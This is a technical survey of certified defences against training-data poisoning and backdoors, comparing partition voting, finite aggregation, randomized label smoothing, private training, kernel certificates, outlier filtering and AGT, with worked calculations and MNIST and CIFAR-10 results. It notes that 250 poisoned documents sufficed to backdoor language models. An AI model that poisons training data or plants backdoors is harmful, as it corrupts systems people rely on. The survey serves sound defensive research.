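Suppose 3,000 models classify a digit, and 1,700 vote for 7, 900 for 1 and the rest for other digits. The formula gives (1,700 − 901)/2 = 399.5, which rounds down to 399. If 400 votes changed from 7 to 1, the two digits would tie at 1,300, and 1 would win the tie. The calculation assumes that one poisoned example can make a model vote for anything, so it requires no knowledge of how the models learn.

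Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The certificate for 399 insertions or deletions therefore covers only 199 altered images. If the attacker can only flip labels, the developer can assign images to parts without looking at the labels, and each flip then changes at most one vote. Every model can also train on all the images, as long as it uses labels only from its own part. Levine and Feizi used this to learn one shared set of features without labels, then trained only a small classifier on top for each model.

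The base models can be deep networks trained with any loss and any optimiser, and they can use batch normalisation and Adam, which cause problems for AGT. But training must be repeatable, and the part an example is assigned to must depend only on that example. Levine and Feizi assign each image by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after division by k. They also sort each part before training, so the order of the file doesn't matter. The code they adapted calculated its normalisation constants from the whole training set, which would have let one image affect every model, so they calculated the constants separately for each part.

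The main drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The table shows results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The median certificate is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. The last column is the reported training time per model multiplied by the number of models, excluding the time to learn shared features.

| Data and attack | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Hours on one GPU |
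|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 |
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, label flips | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 |

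On MNIST, models trained on about 20 images each were wrong half the time, but their combined vote was accurate. CIFAR-10 is harder, and without shared features the method could guarantee the prediction for the median photograph against only nine insertions or deletions of training images. No certificate can exceed half the number of models. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and certifying against that many would require a developer to train at least 500 language models.

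That drawback may be hard to avoid. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least m clean examples to get an input right, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/m poisoned examples among N. A vote among N/m models tolerates up to half that number. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

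Later work improves the constant. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) introduced finite aggregation in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, which uses each piece of data to train several models. A poisoned example can therefore affect several models, but they form a fixed group, and the attacker gains little from members that already vote against the winner. The improvement is modest, according to *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024). In 2023, Rezaei and colleagues proposed run-off election, which adds a second round between the two leading classes, so models that first voted for neither still affect the result.

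The idea also works when examples depend on one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) assigns each edge of a graph to a part based only on the features of the two nodes that the edge connects. Each edge or label then belongs to exactly one part, so changing it affects at most one vote.

### Does voting protect against backdoors?

Partitioning can be used to reason about backdoor attacks, because the voting theorem holds for every input, including one that contains a trigger. If the models label a triggered image correctly and the certificate for that image is 100, then 100 inserted training examples cannot make the trigger work. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts backdoors among the attacks that voting stops, provided the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. In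 the first AGT paper, Sosnin and colleagues write that AGT can be used to reason about backdoor attacks and partitioning can't, which is too strong.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't count the votes for every altered version of an image, but can run ordinary interval bound propagation on each finished model, because its weights are known. Suppose this proves that 620 of 1,000 models vote "stop sign" for every trigger the attacker could use. If the defender assumes that the other 380 all vote for the same wrong class, the certificate covers (620 − 381)/2 insertions, rounded down to 119. PECAN, a defence published by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni in 2023, uses this principle. It has an advantage over AGT's backdoor certificates, because only the input is uncertain in each check, whereas AGT has to allow for uncertain weights as well.

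### Random noise on the labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses a learner that flips each training label at random with probability q and predicts the class that wins most often over all the random flips. This limits an attacker because any noisy set of labels could have come from either the clean or the poisoned dataset. With two classes, each label the attacker flips changes the probability of any noisy set by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q, which is 1.5 when q = 0.4.

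Let p, which must be below one half, be an upper limit on the probability that the noisy learner disagrees with its usual answer. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, give the number r of deliberate flips that the prediction survives as

$$r \le \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\!\big(\tfrac{q}{1-q}\big)}.$$

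With q = 0.4, a disagreement rate p of 1% gives a certificate for 19 flips, and 275 flips require a rate of 10⁻²⁰. Repeated training cannot establish a rate that small. Even if a million trained models all agreed, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is enough for 69 flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use linear classifiers, for which they can bound p by a formula instead of training noisy copies. A network can supply the features, but it has to learn them without labels, and the attacker must not be able to alter the images.

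The noise also lowers accuracy. Levine and Feizi report that smoothing was less than 60% accurate on MNIST even without an attack, and that its median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 175 flips, compared with 392 for voting. The difference was largest in telling 1s from 7s. For attacks of up to 2,000 flips among 13,007 labels, smoothing's certified accuracy was below 70%, but a specialised form of voting kept 95.5% certified accuracy up to 5,952 flips. That is 46% of the labels, close to the half at which the labels could no longer show which digit is which. This is presumably possible because the features already separate the digits, so the labels are needed only to name the two groups.

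Adding noise to the training images themselves has been much less effective. Levine and Feizi cite a method by Weber and colleagues whose largest certificate on the same 13,007 images covered a change amounting to two pixels across the whole training set.

### The comparison on MNIST

Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with voting and smoothing on MNIST for an attacker who flips labels. For AGT they used the full-batch run described earlier, with only three updates on 32 principal components per image. They took the curves for the other two methods from the original papers. AGT's certified accuracy was higher than smoothing's only for small numbers of flips, and never higher than voting's.

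The voting result required training 3,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, based on the times in the table. A developer with many GPUs could train the models in parallel but would still have to store them all and run them all for every prediction. AGT's three updates take about five seconds, although each number of flips requires a separate run.

The comparison is not well controlled because the methods used different features. Levine and Feizi's came from a network trained to recognise how far an image had been rotated, and these are probably more useful than 32 principal components. Some of the gap may therefore come from the features rather than the certificates. Better features would probably help AGT too, but no published experiment shows by how much.

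Voting gives a stronger guarantee than AGT, but only for the ensemble, so it doesn't show how vulnerable a developer's existing training procedure is. AGT can analyse a single model's training as it stands, which Sosnin and colleagues present as its main advantage. That advantage is smaller in practice, because few developers would train a digit classifier with three full-batch updates if they didn't need the certificate. Voting is the better protection for a developer who has the resources and data to train the ensemble.

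### Private training as a defence

Because differentially private training limits the effect of any one record, it also limits what a poisoner can achieve. For pure privacy at level λ, applying the definition n times shows that changing n records can raise or lower a probability by a factor of at most $e^{n\lambda}$. Suppose private training produces a model that predicts class c with probability $p_c$ and the next most likely class with probability $p_b$. Class c remains the most likely prediction if

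$$e^{-n\lambda}\, p_c > e^{n\lambda}\, p_b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n < \frac{1}{2\lambda} \ln \frac{p_c}{p_b}.$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the limit is 14 changed records at λ = 0.1 but only one at λ = 1. At λ = 5, where many private models start to become accurate, the limit is zero.

This covers arbitrary substitutions and any model that private training can handle, but the guarantee is statistical and applies to the most likely prediction over the random noise in training. A developer normally deploys a single model, whose prediction may differ from the most likely one. Estimating $p_c$ and $p_b$ requires training many models, and the attacker must not be able to predict the noise. Xie and colleagues (2022) developed guarantees of this kind for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model. AGT needs similar clipping against arbitrary data but adds no noise,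 so its certificate holds for the specific model the developer deploys.

### Networks wide enough to become simple

As a network's layers become wider, training changes its behaviour in an increasingly predictable way. In the limit of infinite width, the outcome depends on the training inputs only through the neural tangent kernel,

$$Q(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta),\, \nabla_\theta f(x', \theta)\rangle\big].$$

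This is the average, over random initial parameters, of how well the gradients at two inputs line up. If Q is large, training on one input strongly affects the output on the other. With a hinge loss and a weight penalty, an infinitely wide network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine with this kernel:

$$\text{prediction for } x = \text{sign of } \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, Q(x, x_i),$$

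where the labels are −1 or 1 and training chooses the weights αᵢ. The machine's training problem is convex, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solution exactly, and there is no sequence of updates to follow.

In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch and colleagues (2024) used this to certify networks against small changes to training features. Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) did the same for label flips and obtained exact answers, but their mixed-integer program could handle only a few hundred training examples.

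Mohgaonkar and colleagues removed that limit by using a very strong weight penalty. Training cannot raise any αᵢ above a constant C. They prove that if C is at most 1 divided by the largest row sum of |Q| over the training set, every αᵢ equals C whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a weighted vote of the training labels, and the best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most. Suppose six examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, −1 and −2 to a positive prediction, for a total of 11. Flipping the label with the largest contribution lowers the total to 1, and flipping the next lowers it to −7. No single flip changes the prediction, but some pairs of flips do. Sorting the contributions gives the exact answer almost instantly, even for 50,000 examples.

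On CIFAR-10, a single model of this kind still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's ensembles could not certify anything beyond 500 flips, the limit for 1,000 votes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also ran AGT on a linear layer over the same features for two epochs, and their own certificate was much stronger than AGT's at every clipping level they tried. However, the two models were similar but not identical, and a task with ten classes and label flips is a particularly bad case for AGT's intervals.

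The weakness of kernel certificates is that they strictly hold only for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has w units, its output differs from the kernel machine's, with high probability, by at most an amount proportional to ln w/√w. Widening the layers from a thousand units to a million shrinks this bound only about 16-fold. AGT's certificates are looser, but they hold for networks of any width.

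### Filtering outliers and counting examples

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bounded the loss of a linear model when the defender first discards outliers. Let F be the region of inputs and labels that the filter accepts, for instance all points within a certain distance of the centre of their class. If the attacker adds n points to N clean ones, the poisoned model's average loss on the clean data is at most

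$$\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i, \theta), y_i\big) + \frac{n}{N} \max_{(x, y) \in F} L\big(f(x, \theta), y\big) \right].$$

In a real attack, the attacker chooses the poison before training finds the best θ. The formula instead lets the attacker choose the poison after seeing θ, which can only help the attacker. If some θ has an average clean loss of 0.1 and a worst loss of 2 inside F, adding 3% of poison cannot push the clean loss above 0.1 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16.

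The guarantee covers average loss, so it cannot protect a particular image, and it extends to new data only if that data resembles the clean training set. The filter must also be independent of the poison. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* notes that a filter performs poorly when the defender calculates the class centres from the poisoned data, because an attacker can shift the centres so that the filter accepts more poison.

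Antidote, the decision-tree tool by Drews and colleagues, is much closer to AGT because it also uses abstract interpretation. It represents every dataset that results from removing up to n examples by the full dataset and the number n. If a branch of the tree holds 60 positive and 40 negative examples and n = 5, the positive share lies between 55/95 = 58% and 60/95 = 63%, so the branch still predicts "positive". When removals could change which yes-or-no question the algorithm picks, Antidote follows every question that might be picked. It loses precision at these choices, but a small tree makes only a few of them.

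### Certificates inside an ensemble

Voting assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model, which is often too pessimistic. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining voting with AGT in both AGT papers, and at least two projects have since tried it.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues first calculate how many label flips each model in the ensemble can withstand. Suppose seven models vote for class A and three for class B, and ties go to A. The ordinary certificate covers two flips, because three changed votes would let B win. If changing any A model's vote takes at least six flips in its own part of the data, the attacker needs 3 × 6 = 18 flips, and the certificate rises to 17. When the models withstand different numbers of flips, finding the fewest flips that would change the outcome is a knapsack problem, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of models for each class.

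The extra information helps most when the parts are large. With many small parts, a single flip is often enough to control a model, and the new certificate is no better than the old one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained wide networks with squared error on CIFAR-10 and certified a median of 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. They conclude that using many parts may be unnecessary. But Levine and Feizi had already reached a median of 392 on the same kind of features with 1,000 simple classifiers, so the result shows only that fewer parts can be better for one type of model.

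They also used AGT to certify the individual models, here linear classifiers with ordinary finite width. For each model and test image, they raised AGT's budget one flip at a time until the certificate failed. This gave substantially higher certified accuracy than voting alone. Because it requires a separate AGT run for each budget and part, they tried it only on CIFAR-10 with few parts.

*Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, Ooi's thesis from Imperial College London, also places AGT inside an ensemble, but its largest reported gain comes from collective certificates. Ooi computes these with a mixed-integer program that finds the one set of poisoned examples that does the most harm to a whole batch of test images. This certified up to 14% more test images than checking each one separately, and the program also works with finite aggregation and run-off election.
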